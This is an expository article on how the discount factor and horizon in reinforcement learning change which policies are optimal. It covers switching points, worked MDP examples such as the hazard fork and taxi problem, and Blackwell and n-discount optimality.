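# How changing the discount factor or the horizon changes what a reinforcement learning agent does

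## Discount factors, horizons and optimal policies

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. A trainer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to what happens at each step, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase the total. To define that total, the trainer also chooses a discount factor and a horizon. The discount factor, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for each step of delay. The horizon is the number of steps over which rewards count. Changing either can change which behaviour is best, even if the reward function stays the same.

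### Markov decision processes

The usual mathematical model of such a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, builds it from five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities that an action in one state leads to another, a reward function, and a distribution over starting states. At each step the agent is in some state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r and arrives in a new state s′. "Markov" means that the probabilities of s′ and r depend only on s and a. Zhao treats this as a requirement that the state contain everything about the past that affects the future.

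The running example is a small MDP. An agent starts at home, where it receives a reward of 1 for every step it stays. Five steps away is a second place where it receives 3 per step forever. The walk there gives no reward, the path runs one way, and the agent cannot stop on it. The MDP therefore has six states (home, four points along the path, and the far place), and the only real decision is whether to leave home.

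A policy π is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random. The return is the sum of rewards that the agent collects from some step onward, with the discount applied:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The value function V^π(s) is the expected return of an agent that starts in s and follows π. The Q-function Q^π(s, a) is the expected return of an agent that starts in s, takes action a once, and follows π after that. Since the return from now on equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the next step on, values obey a recursion, the Bellman equation:

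V^π(s) = E[ r + γV^π(s′) ]

where E stands for the average over the policy's choices and the environment's chances. One policy is at least as good as another if its value is at least as high in every state. An optimal policy is at least as good as all the others, and every finite MDP has one that involves no randomness. The values of optimal policies satisfy the Bellman optimality equations, which *Learning to Drive Safely with Hybrid Options* (2025) gives for both functions:

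V\*(s) = max over a of E[ r + γV\*(s′) ]

Q\*(s, a) = E[ r + γ · max over a′ of Q\*(s′, a′) ]

To act optimally, an agent picks in each state the action with the highest Q\*.

The discount factor γ appears in every one of these equations but is not one of the five parts of the MDP. *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also leaves γ out of the MDP and introduces it only when defining value. Zhao's definition of a better policy therefore begins, "In an MDP with certain discount γ". Strictly, the phrase "the optimal policy of this MDP" is incomplete unless the discount factor is also given.

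### Effective and fixed horizons

If an agent receives a reward of 1 at every step forever, its discounted return is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ). This number is the effective horizon, a rough measure of how many steps ahead rewards still matter. It is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, describe using a γ below 1 as roughly equivalent to ignoring the effects of an action that arrive much more than 1/(1−γ) steps later.

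The usual horizon of 100 steps at γ = 0.99 is only a rough figure, because about 37% of the total weight lies beyond step 100. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, defines the horizon more strictly as the smallest number of steps after which no more than a chosen share ε of the weight remains. For ordinary discounting, this is log ε / log γ, rounded up. With ε at 1% and γ at 0.99, it is 459 steps, more than four times the usual figure.

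Under a fixed horizon H, rewards count fully for H steps and then not at all, whereas discounting reduces their weight gradually. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, begins with an objective of this kind, the undiscounted sum of expected rewards up to a last step. A trainer can also combine a fixed horizon with discounting. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a fixed episode length keeps the return bounded even with γ = 1, but that practitioners commonly keep γ below 1 to give short-term rewards more priority.

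### Termination and truncation

Training usually proceeds in episodes, and the environment resets after each one. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), the paper on a widely used software interface for reinforcement learning tasks, distinguishes two reasons an episode can end, which are easy to confuse. An episode terminates when the agent reaches a state that ends the task, typically by success or failure. It is truncated when it reaches the trainer's time limit, although the task could have continued.

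Many algorithms learn by bootstrapping, which means they use their current estimate of the next state's value in place of rewards that have not arrived yet. After termination the agent can earn no more rewards, so this value should be zero. After truncation the agent would have gone on earning rewards, so the algorithm should use its estimate for the last state it reached. *rl-triton* (2026), a set of GPU routines for this kind of calculation, implements the same rule, using a supplied continuation value after truncation.

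Towers and colleagues illustrate this with a car race over a set number of laps. If crossing the finish line terminates the episode, the best policy may leave the car about to crash just past the line, because the episode ends before the crash. If crossing it only truncates the episode, the agent has a reason to drive as though the race continued, which earns less reward within the counted laps but is safer towards the end.

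A step limit in the code is not enough to identify the horizon, because the same limit can be used for either of two tasks that Pardo and colleagues distinguish. In one, the agent should do as well as possible within the limit. In the other, it should do well indefinitely, and the trainer cuts episodes short only to give it more varied experience. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) examines standard simulated walking and running tasks, which have a default limit of 1,000 steps. In HalfCheetah, only the time limit ends an episode, while in Hopper, Ant and some others, episodes can also end naturally. According to the paper, researchers often overlook how these limits are treated or don't document it, even though it affects the final policy.

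### Why trainers discount

Sometimes early reward really is worth more. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, interpret γ economically as an interest rate of (1−γ)/γ per step, about 1% at γ = 0.99. They also show that discounting is exactly equivalent to a constant risk of stopping. If the process has a chance of 1−γ of stopping at every step, whatever the agent does, the expected undiscounted total up to the stop equals the discounted return. In the running example with γ = 0.75, the agent would survive to collect its first payment at the far place about 24% of the time, so staying at home looks sensible. The equivalence does not hold when the risk depends on where the agent is or what it does, as real risks often do.

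In *Why wait?*, Tannira and Bettencourt (2026) compare discounting across biology, economics and machine learning. They attribute it to impatience, the risk of never collecting the reward, or a changing standard of value, as with inflation. They observe that in reinforcement learning, people mostly choose γ for computational convenience.

Discounting is convenient partly because it keeps the sums finite. Without discounting or a horizon, the agent that stays at home collects 1 + 1 + 1 + … and the agent that walks eventually collects 3 + 3 + 3 + …. Both totals are infinite, so they can't be used to rank the two policies. With γ below 1 and bounded rewards, no return can exceed the largest reward divided by 1−γ. Discounting also makes the Bellman equations easier to solve. Each pass of the optimality equation over a table of guessed values multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so repeated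 passes converge to the unique solution from any starting guess.

When an agent learns from samples, noise is another reason to discount. Schulman and colleagues explain that the effect of one action gets mixed up with the effects of past and future actions, and that this worsens as the time span grows. Giving less weight to delayed rewards lowers the variance of the estimates but introduces bias. The researchers consider bias more dangerous because more data reduces variance, whereas a biased algorithm can settle on a poor solution however much data it gets.

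### Part of the task, or a setting of the algorithm

Depending on the motive, γ is part of either the task or the solution method. When γ represents an interest rate or a risk of shutdown, it belongs to the task, and a policy that is optimal for that γ is the right answer. Dewanto and Gallagher call γ artificial when the environment has no discounting of its own and γ is part of the solution method. Schulman and colleagues explicitly use an artificial γ. Their stated goal is to maximize the undiscounted total reward, and they use γ to reduce variance.

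In practice, people choose the discount factor γ for reasons specific to their setup. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026), which applies reinforcement learning to diffusion models, sets γ to 1 because its episodes are short and the reward comes at the end. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) trains agents to adjust the settings of a genetic algorithm and tries several values of γ. Higher values gave better policies under two of its reward functions, especially on larger problems, but made learning less stable. Zhao thinks γ should ideally come from the task, but that deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, has made this less clear-cut because a lower γ often makes training much more stable, even when the true objective has no discounting.

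The training discount is the γ that the learning algorithm uses, and the evaluation discount is the γ, often 1, that people use to judge the result. A difference between them may be a harmless approximation, but it may also mean that the algorithm is optimizing for a different policy from the one the trainer wants, which better learning will not fix.

### The threshold in the running example

The two policies in the example are easy to price. Staying at home pays 1 at every step, which is worth 1/(1−γ). Walking pays nothing for five steps and 3 at every step after that, which is worth 3γ⁵/(1−γ). The factor 1/(1−γ) appears on both sides and cancels, so walking is better exactly when

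3γ⁵ > 1, that is, when γ > (1/3)^(1/5) ≈ 0.803.

| γ | Value of staying (also the effective horizon) | Value of walking | Optimal choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 4.00 | 2.85 | stay |
| 0.80 | 5.00 | 4.92 | stay |
| 0.85 | 6.67 | 8.87 | walk |
| 0.90 | 10.00 | 17.71 | walk |
| 0.99 | 100.00 | 285.30 | walk |

The Bellman equations give the same result step by step. At γ = 0.9, the far place is worth 3/(1−0.9) = 30. Each step back along the path multiplies this by 0.9, so leaving home now is worth 17.71. Staying one more step and then leaving is worth 1 + 0.9 × 17.71 = 16.94, so the agent should leave at once.

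Tannira and Bettencourt's general rule is to wait as long as the reward grows faster than the discount rate, which in reinforcement learning is −ln γ per step. Walking five steps raises the reward from 1 to 3, an average growth rate of (ln 3)/5, or about 0.22 per step. The discount rate falls below this when γ exceeds 0.803, so their rule gives the same threshold.

The effective horizon at the threshold is about five steps, which happens to be the length of the walk. How far ahead an agent has to look depends on the size of the far reward as well as its distance. If the far reward were 30, the threshold would fall to about 0.51 and the effective horizon there to about two steps, even though the walk would be the same length.

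Near the threshold the two values are almost equal, differing by less than 2% at γ = 0.80, but the optimal behaviour changes abruptly. Below the threshold the optimal agent never leaves home, while above it the agent leaves immediately and ends up with three times the reward per step. Someone who cares about long-run reward but trains with γ = 0.75 will get an agent that stays at home forever, even if the learner is perfect and the reward function correctly gives more reward at the far place.

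This example has a single switching point, a value of γ at which the set of optimal policies changes. Other tasks have several, and under a fixed horizon the optimal action can similarly change with the number of steps left. The best-known guarantee that a change preserves optimal policies, the one for potential-based shaping, covers additions to the reward at a given γ, not changes to γ itself. The reward function in the example specifies the reward for a step at each place. It doesn't specify how much a reward now is worth relative to one five steps later, or when to stop counting rewards. What else does a reward function leave undetermined until someone sets the discount factor and the horizon?

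## How a change of discount factor switches the optimal policy

The running example has a single switching point, at γ ≈ 0.803. A finite MDP with more states and actions has far more policies to compare, but its best policy can still change at only finitely many values of γ. This follows from the formula for a policy's value, which also explains how raising γ can change behaviour one way and then back again.

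### The value of a policy as a function of γ

Take a policy that picks one fixed action in each state. Let r be the list of expected rewards it earns in each state, and let P be the table of probabilities with which it moves from each state to each other state. The Bellman equation for all states at once is

v = r + γPv, which rearranges to (I − γP)v = r,

where I is the identity matrix. This is a system of linear equations with one equation and one unknown per state. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, solve it with Cramer's rule, a formula that gives each unknown as one determinant divided by another:

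v(s) = det(A_s) / det(A), where A = I − γP

and A_s is the matrix A with r in place of the column for state s. A determinant is a sum of products of a matrix's entries, and every entry here is either a constant or a constant plus a multiple of γ. Both determinants are therefore polynomials in γ. The value of a fixed policy is a ratio of two polynomials, and the denominator is never zero for γ below 1.

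A variant of the running example shows the rule at work. Instead of a five-step path there is now a stiff door between home and the far place, and it opens on half of all attempts. An agent that tries the door earns nothing on that step. For an agent that keeps trying until it gets through, the equations are

(1 − γ/2) · v(home) − (γ/2) · v(far) = 0

(1 − γ) · v(far) = 3

and Cramer's rule gives

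v(home) = (3γ/2) / [(1 − γ/2)(1 − γ)].

Staying at home is still worth 1/(1−γ). The value of trying the door minus the value of staying is (4γ − 2) / [(2 − γ)(1 − γ)]. The denominator is positive for every γ below 1, so the difference has the same sign as 4γ − 2, and the agent should try the door when γ is above 0.5.

The same subtraction works for any two policies. In any given state, the difference between their values is a ratio of polynomials in γ, which is zero only where its numerator is zero. A polynomial that isn't zero everywhere has no more roots than its degree, so the two values are either equal for every γ or equal at only finitely many. For a task with n states, Grand-Clément and Petrik give the degree of this numerator as 2n − 1 and show that γ = 1 is always a root, which leaves at most 2n − 2 ties below 1.

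### From crossings to intervals

A finite MDP has finitely many policies of this kind, so there are finitely many values of γ at which some pair of them ties. Between two neighbouring values, the ranking of the policies in each state stays the same, and so does the set of optimal policies. Many of these ties don't affect the optimal set, because both policies are worse than a third. The values at which the optimal set does change are the switching points, and they divide the range of γ from 0 to 1 into finitely many intervals.

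This division has been standard for decades. Smallwood (1966), in *Optimum Policy Regions for Markov Processes with Discounting*, starts from the problem that people often do not know exactly which discount factor to use. He gives a procedure for finding the γ at which two policies are equally good, and extends it to find which policy is optimal at each γ. Hordijk, Dekker and Kallenberg (1985), in *Sensitivity-Analysis in Discounted Markovian Decision Problems*, credit the division to Smallwood and to an earlier paper by the statistician David Blackwell.

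Feinberg and He (2026) state in *Differential Properties of Objective and Value Functions for Discounted Markov Decision Processes* that the set of optimal policies is constant on each of finitely many open intervals of the discount factor γ and changes at the points between them, which they call irregular points. Because the optimal value is continuous in γ, the policies that are optimal just below an irregular point and those that are optimal just above it are all optimal at that point.

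Feinberg and He also bound how fast the optimal value can change. If γ rises from α to β, the optimal value of any state changes by at most (β − α)/(1 − β) times the largest absolute value of any state at α. For a rise from 0.80 to 0.81, the limit is about 5% of that largest value. They point out that someone who has solved a task at one discount factor can use such bounds to estimate its value at another without solving it again. But the estimate does not give the new optimal policy. In the running example, the optimal policy switches between 0.80 and 0.81, and the bound would be the same if it did not switch.

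### A task with three switches

Hordijk and colleagues work through a problem from Ronald Howard's 1960 book on dynamic programming, about a taxi driver who serves three towns. In their version, the driver has two ways of looking for a fare in each town, which makes eight policies. The first way always pays more immediately, but the second makes the driver much more likely to be in town 2 next, where fares are highest.

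| Town | Expected reward now, first way | Expected reward now, second way | Chance of being in town 2 next (first way, second way) | Second way is optimal above γ of about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 15 | 0, 7/8 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 7 | 4 | 1/4, 3/4 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 8 | 2.75 | 1/4, 3/4 | 0.79 |

When γ is below 0.14, the driver should take the higher immediate reward in every town. As γ rises, the optimal policy changes in one town at a time, and above 0.79 the driver should use the second way everywhere. The towns switch in order of how much immediate reward the second way gives up, which is 1 in town 2, 3 in town 3 and 5.25 in town 1. By the bound above, the eight policies could tie at up to 336 values of γ (28 pairs of policies, three states, and four ties per pair in each state), but the optimal policy switches at only three.

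In this problem, a driver with a higher γ accepts more and larger sacrifices to be in a better town later. Once a sacrifice becomes worthwhile, it remains worthwhile at every higher γ. This pattern does not hold for every problem with discounting.

### Where the argument stops

The argument depends on the agent having a finite number of policies, which is why the optimal policy stays the same over long ranges of γ and then switches abruptly. With a continuous range of choices, it can change smoothly instead. Suppose an agent has one unit of fuel, burns any fraction c of it now and the rest at the next step, and earns the square root of each amount. The best fraction is c = 1/(1 + γ²), which falls smoothly from 1 at γ = 0 towards 0.5 as γ approaches 1. Each γ therefore has its own optimal policy, and there is no interval of γ over which the policy stays the same.

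The list of candidate policies can also be infinite even when states and actions are finite. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (Pitera and Stettner, 2026) studies agents that care about the spread of their total reward as well as its average. With discounting, such an agent's sensitivity to risk in effect shrinks at every step, so the best action in a state may depend on how many steps have passed. Each candidate is then an endless sequence of rules, one for each step. There are infinitely many such sequences, so the proof no longer works. For the ordinary expected return, the best action depends only on the state, so a finite list is enough.

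### Two forks

Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, give two small tasks in which the agent makes a single choice, left or right, and then collects whatever follows. In the first, which they call the hazard fork, going left pays 10 immediately. Going right pays 0, then 50, then −50. The two values are

left: 10

right: 50γ − 50γ²

and they are equal when γ² − γ + 0.2 = 0, which gives γ ≈ 0.276 and γ ≈ 0.724. The right branch is better between these two values, and the left branch is better on either side.

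The agent goes left at low and high γ for different reasons. At γ = 0.1 the right branch is worth only 4.5 because the reward of 50 is heavily discounted. At γ = 0.9 it is also worth 4.5, because the loss of 50 one step later cancels most of the gain. At intermediate γ the agent goes right, because the gain is discounted less than at γ = 0.1 and the loss cancels less of it than at γ = 0.9. The value of the right branch peaks at 12.5 when γ = 0.5, a quarter more than the value of the left branch.

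The optimal policy can be the same at two values of γ and different at values between them. A trainer who tested only γ = 0.2 and γ = 0.9 on this task would see the same choice both times and might wrongly conclude that the discount factor makes no difference.

The second task, the trap-jackpot fork, behaves more like the running example. The left branch pays 10 again, and the right branch leads to a jackpot. The values that Samiei and colleagues list for the right branch fit the formula 200γ⁴, a reward of 200 delayed by four steps. The two branches are worth the same at γ = (10/200)^(1/4) ≈ 0.473. Samiei and colleagues put the switch at 0.5, but in their table the right branch is already ahead there, at 12.5 against 10. The table goes up in steps of 0.1, which is too coarse to locate the switch.

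Descartes' rule of signs explains why the optimal choice switches twice in the hazard fork and once in the trap-jackpot fork. Under this rule, a polynomial has at most as many positive roots as its list of coefficients has changes of sign, ignoring zeros. For two fixed reward streams, the difference in discounted return is a polynomial in γ, and its coefficients are the differences in reward at each step. Left minus right is 10, −50, 50 in the hazard fork, which has two changes of sign, and 10, 0, 0, 0, −200 in the trap-jackpot fork, which has one. So if one option gives less reward at first and at least as much at every later step, raising γ can switch the choice at most once, and only towards that option. The choice can switch back only if that option's reward falls below the other's again at a later step, as when a gain is followed by a loss.

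### Any number of reversals

The optimal policy in the hazard fork switches only once, but Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that there is no limit to how many times an optimal policy can switch. For any even number of discount factors between 0 and 1, they show that some MDP with just two policies switches at exactly those values (Theorem 3.7). The two policies alternate as the unique optimum from one interval to the next.

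The proof builds the task. In the starting state, the first action pays 1 and ends everything. The second action sends the agent down a fixed chain that pays r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on before it too ends. The value of the chain is

r₀ + r₁γ + r₂γ² + …

which is a polynomial whose coefficients the designer can choose freely. Interpolation, the standard method for drawing a polynomial through given points, then supplies rewards for which the chain is worth exactly 1 at every chosen γ and 0.9 at γ = 0. With no more roots available than the chosen ones, the difference between the actions must change sign at each of them. The first action is therefore best up to the first chosen value, the chain is best up to the second, and so on.

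Grand-Clément and Petrik plot a case where the optimal policy switches at discount factors of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Solving for the rewards gives a chain with successive rewards of roughly 0.90, 1.04, −3.65, 5.21 and −2.60. The other action gives a single reward of 1. The differences between the two reward sequences change sign four times, as Descartes' rule of signs requires for four switches.

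The theorem establishes which action is better, but not by how much. Here, for every γ between 0.2 and 0.8, the two actions differ in value by less than half a percent, so a learner working from noisy samples would struggle to tell them apart. Multiplying the rewards on the chain would not help much, because the gap in that range stays below a tenth of a percent of the largest reward. Four evenly spaced reversals therefore require large gains and losses that almost cancel, which few trainers would deliberately write into a reward function. A single reversal requires much less. In the hazard fork, one gain and one loss are enough, and the actions differ in value by up to 25%.

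At some switching points, the same policy is optimal on both sides. Another of Grand-Clément and Petrik's examples offers three actions, worth 1, 6γ − 8γ² and (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ². The second action is best between γ = 0.25 and γ = 0.5, and the first is best everywhere else. The third action's value peaks at 1 when γ = 0.75, so it is optimal only there, tied with the first. An algorithm that solved the task at exactly 0.75 could return the third action, even though the first is better at every nearby discount factor. Such isolated ties matter in working out how high γ must be before the set of optimal policies stops changing.

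### When the discount factor has no effect

In some tasks, γ makes no difference to which policies are optimal. The simplest are those in which actions do not affect what happens next. For example, when a program picks an advertisement for each of a stream of unrelated visitors, its choice does not influence who arrives afterwards. The expected value of later rewards is the same whichever action the agent takes, so the best action is the one with the highest expected immediate reward, whatever γ is. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that in such a task the agent never has to choose between a smaller reward sooner and a larger one later.

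Feinberg and He identify another case, in which the optimal value is the same in every state at one discount factor. The same policies are then optimal at every discount factor. This happens when the highest reward in the task is available in every state, so an agent can earn it at every step wherever it goes. The agent has no reason to look ahead, because no state is better than any other.

In a maze with deterministic moves, suppose the only reward is a positive reward R for reaching the goal, which ends the episode. A route of d steps is then worth γ^(d−1)R. For any γ strictly between 0 and 1, this value shrinks as d grows, so the shortest route is optimal at both γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.999. At γ = 1, every route that reaches the goal is worth R, so its length doesn't matter. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, so all actions tie unless the goal is one step away.

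With small additions to the maze, the optimal policy depends on the discount factor again. Suppose a two-step route reaches the goal only 70% of the time and otherwise ends in failure, while a six-step route always succeeds. The safe route is better when γ⁵ > 0.7γ, or γ above about 0.915. The agent faces the same kind of choice in gridworlds where wind can blow it off a cliff.

The effect of a step cost depends on what else the agent can do. If every move costs the same and the agent has to keep moving until it reaches the goal, the shortest route is still best for every γ between 0 and 1. But suppose the agent may also stand still for free, the goal is worth 10 and lies five steps away, and each step costs 1. Setting out is then worth

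−1 − γ − γ² − γ³ + 9γ⁴

which is positive only for γ above about 0.74. Below that, the optimal agent never moves, even though the trip earns 5 more than it costs when nothing is discounted.

When routes carry different penalties, the optimal policy can switch and then switch back as γ rises. Suppose a three-step shortcut to the same goal begins with a muddy step that gives a reward of −3, while a six-step detour has no penalty. The shortcut is worth 10γ² − 3 and the detour 10γ⁵. Below γ ≈ 0.635 the agent should take the detour, because the mud's penalty comes at once and the later goal reward is heavily discounted. Between 0.635 and about 0.823 it should go through the mud to reach the goal sooner. Above that, the detour is better again, because discounting is so weak that the extra wait reduces the value of the goal reward by less than 3.

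A second prize has a simpler effect. If a near goal worth R₁ takes d₁ steps and a far goal worth R₂ takes d₂ steps, and the agent can have only one of them, the far goal is better when

γ > (R₁/R₂)^(1/(d₂ − d₁)).

The trap-jackpot fork is this task with rewards of 10 and 200, where the larger reward is four steps farther away. Whenever the farther reward is larger, the optimal policy switches at a threshold discount factor between 0 and 1.

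The thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) suggests that in the vast majority of deterministic environments, some reward function would make the optimal action in some state depend on γ. One requirement is that the agent can move from that state to two others, one of which leads in a single step to a state that the other does not. The thesis describes the full condition as easily fulfilled. The optimal policy for a particular reward function, like the one in the maze, may still not depend on γ.

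Skalse and Abate reach a related result about inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to work out an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Suppose the agent's choice affects where it goes next in at least one state. Then, under the standard models of how behaviour follows from reward, for any two different discount factors, however close, there are two reward functions that produce identical behaviour at the first and have different optimal policies at the second. So even with unlimited data on an agent acting at γ = 0.99, an observer cannot in general work out from its behaviour alone what would be optimal for it at γ = 0.98.

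## Policies that stay optimal as the discount factor approaches one

A finite MDP has finitely many switching points, so above the last one the set of optimal policies stays the same however close γ gets to 1. A policy is Blackwell-optimal if it is optimal at every discount factor between some value below 1 and 1 itself. The name comes from David Blackwell, who proved in 1962 that every finite MDP has such a policy. In the running example, the Blackwell-optimal policy is to walk to the far place, which is optimal at every γ above 0.803. In the hazard fork, it is to go left, which is optimal at every γ above 0.724. Going left is also optimal at very low γ, but the definition depends only on values of γ near 1.

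Grand-Clément and Petrik recommend Blackwell optimality for tasks that have no natural or known discount factor. A trainer who discounts only for convenience can aim for a Blackwell-optimal policy without justifying a particular γ. But to find one by ordinary discounted training, the trainer needs to know how close γ must be to 1, which depends heavily on the task.

### Why one always exists in a finite task

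The proof uses only two facts. There are finitely many policies, and each policy's value in a given state is a ratio of polynomials in γ, so the values of any two policies in that state are either equal at every γ or equal at only finitely many.

For each pair of policies and each state, let the crossing point be the largest γ below 1 at which the two policies have equal value, or 0 if their values are equal for every γ or for none. There are finitely many crossing points, all below 1, so the largest of them, γ̄, is also below 1. Suppose a policy π is optimal at some discount factor above γ̄. Then in every state, π is worth at least as much there as any other policy. Unless the two values are always equal, their difference is never zero above γ̄, so it cannot change sign there. Therefore π is optimal for every discount factor between γ̄ and 1.

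In the running example, γ̄ is 0.803, the only discount factor at which policies tie. In larger tasks, γ̄ can be higher than necessary because its definition also includes ties that don't affect which policies are optimal.

The proof requires the list of ties to be finite. The numbers in an infinite list, such as 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on, can all be below 1 and still get arbitrarily close to it. If the ties did this, no γ below 1 would be above all of them, and the proof would not work.

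### Gain and bias

As γ approaches 1, the value of a policy that keeps earning rewards grows without limit. Dewanto and Gallagher set out an expansion, due to Blackwell, that splits this value into a part that grows, a part that stays fixed and a part that disappears:

V(s) = g/(1−γ) + b + e(γ)

Here g is the gain, the long-run average reward per step. The bias b is the total amount by which the policy's rewards exceed or fall short of the gain before the policy settles into its long-run behaviour. The last term, e(γ), goes to zero as γ approaches 1.

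An agent that stays at home has a gain of 1 and a bias of 0. An agent that walks has a gain of 3, but it receives 0 instead of 3 for the first five steps, so its bias is −15. At γ = 0.99, the first two terms of the walking agent's discounted value sum to 300 − 15 = 285, and the exact value is 285.30.

The two terms also give a quick estimate of the threshold. Walking adds 2 to the gain and takes 15 off the bias, so it should be better once 2/(1−γ) exceeds 15, which happens at an effective horizon of 7.5 steps, or γ of about 0.867. The true threshold is 0.803. The estimate is too high because it ignores the last term, which is still about 4.9 for the walking policy at γ = 0.803.

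When two policies differ in gain, the difference between their first terms grows without limit as γ approaches 1 and eventually outweighs the differences between their other terms. Bias therefore matters only when comparing policies with the same gain. A Blackwell-optimal policy must have the highest possible gain, which makes it average-optimal.

A Blackwell-optimal policy puts long-run average reward ahead of any one-time reward, however large, and a trainer may not want this. Suppose an agent can give up a reward of 1,000 now in exchange for an extra 0.001 per step forever. A Blackwell-optimal policy accepts, although the agent needs a million steps to recover what it gave up. If the system will only run for a week, a policy optimal at a lower γ may be much closer to what its owner wants.

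### Why average reward is not enough

Every Blackwell-optimal policy is average-optimal, but not every average-optimal policy is Blackwell-optimal. Suppose an agent can press a button for a single immediate reward of 1 or leave it alone, and receives nothing afterwards either way. The long-run average reward is 0 for both choices, so both are average-optimal. At every γ, pressing has a discounted return of 1 and not pressing has a return of 0, so only pressing is Blackwell-optimal.

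The same weakness allows an average-optimal agent to waste time. In the running example, an agent that leaves home with a probability of 1% at each step stays for 99 steps on average before it sets out, earning 1 per step instead of 3. Its gain is still 3, the same as that of an agent that leaves at once, but its bias is lower, at −213 compared with −15. At γ = 0.99, its value is about 193, compared with about 285 for the agent that leaves at once.

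Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille (2023), in *Beyond discounted returns*, give a medical reason to care about policies that stay optimal as the discount factor approaches one. Doctors want a patient to survive to discharge, but they also care about the patient's condition before then. Average reward over an infinite horizon doesn't reflect that condition, because it ignores anything that happens in a finite time.

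Between average and Blackwell optimality there is a ladder of criteria, which Arthur Veinott published in 1969. A policy π\* is n-discount optimal if, for every rival π and every state s,

limit as γ → 1 of [V^π\*(s) − V^π(s)] / (1−γ)^n ≥ 0

where n can be −1, 0, 1, 2 and so on. At n = −1, the formula multiplies the difference by 1−γ, which shrinks everything except a difference in gain. At n = 0 the difference stands as it is, so bias counts too. From n = 1 upwards, the formula divides by a quantity that is going to zero, which magnifies differences that would otherwise vanish. A policy that is n-discount optimal is also optimal at every lower rung, and a policy that is optimal at every rung is Blackwell-optimal.

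The small choices in the table show what each level adds. Except in the first row, the agent receives no rewards other than those listed.

| Better option | Worse option | Difference in value | Lowest n that rules out the worse option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the far place | Stay at home | (3γ⁵ − 1)/(1−γ) | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, then 0 | 0, then 1 | 1 − γ | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0, 2, 0 | (1 − γ)² | 2 |

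In the third row, both options give a total reward of 1, so an agent that maximizes the undiscounted sum has no reason to prefer the earlier reward. In the fourth, the options have the same total and the same average delay, but the first is still better at every γ below 1. Blackwell optimality therefore differs from optimality at γ = 1. In the maze whose only reward is at the goal, all successful routes tie at γ = 1, but only the shortest is Blackwell-optimal.

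Dewanto and Gallagher report Veinott's result that a policy is Blackwell-optimal if it is n-discount optimal for n equal to the number of states in the task, so higher values of n don't need to be checked. Later work lowered the required n.

### One optimal policy, or all of them

Even if a policy is optimal at every discount factor γ above 0.5, training at one of those values may produce a different policy, because others may be tied with it there. Grand-Clément and Petrik therefore separate two thresholds. The first, γ(π), is the smallest discount factor from which a given Blackwell-optimal policy π stays optimal. The second, the Blackwell discount factor γ_bw, applies to the whole task and is the smallest value above which the discounted-optimal policies are exactly the Blackwell-optimal ones.

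Their example is the three-action task from the previous section. The first action is the only Blackwell-optimal one, and it is optimal at every γ from 1/2 upwards, so its γ(π) is 1/2. But the third action ties with it at the isolated point γ = 3/4, so γ_bw is 3/4.

According to Grand-Clément and Petrik, earlier papers often overlooked this difference. Dewanto and Gallagher, for instance, write γ_Bw for the quantity called γ(π) here, so the same symbol can refer to different numbers in different papers.

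Grand-Clément and Petrik also incorrectly describe the third action as not average-optimal. All three actions lead to a state that gives a reward of 0 forever, so they all have a gain of 0 and are average-optimal. A small change to the rewards makes the stronger claim true. Suppose one policy receives a reward of 1 at every step, and another receives 0, then 8/3, then 8/9 at every step after that. The second policy has the lower gain, 8/9 against 1. At γ = 0.75 both have a discounted return of exactly 4, and at every other γ the first is better. A solver at 0.75 could therefore return the lower-gain policy, even though the other is optimal at every discount factor.

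Exact ties at a single γ would rarely cause problems if learning were exact, but approximate learning can also have trouble at nearby values of γ. In the three-action task, the third action's value is within 1% of the first's for every γ between 0.675 and 0.825, so an algorithm that is accurate only to 1% could choose the third action anywhere in that range.

### How near to one is near enough

A trainer who knew γ_bw could solve the task at any higher discount factor and be sure of a Blackwell-optimal policy. Finding γ_bw exactly can be as hard as finding the policy itself, so Grand-Clément and Petrik look for a number that γ_bw cannot exceed. Write S for the number of states. Suppose that all transition probabilities and rewards are fractions with the same denominator m, and that no reward has a numerator larger in size than r∞. In the February 2023 version of their paper, they prove that

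γ_bw < 1 − η, where η = 1 / [2 · N^(N/2 + 2) · (L + 1)^N]

with N = 2S − 1 and L = 2S · r∞ · m^(2S) · 4^S.

The formula relies on the fact that two different roots of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients cannot be arbitrarily close together. Two policies tie where a certain polynomial in γ is zero, and γ = 1 is always a root. Multiplying the polynomial by m^(2S) turns its coefficients into whole numbers. A 1979 theorem by Siegfried Rump then gives a minimum distance between different roots, based on the polynomial's degree N and on L, an upper bound on the total size of its coefficients, so every tie below 1 must be at least that far from 1.

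The smallest interesting case has two states, with m = 1 and r∞ = 1. Then N = 3 and L = 64, which gives η ≈ 3.9 × 10⁻⁸. The guarantee holds at a discount factor of about 1 − 4 × 10⁻⁸, or an effective horizon of roughly 26 million steps.

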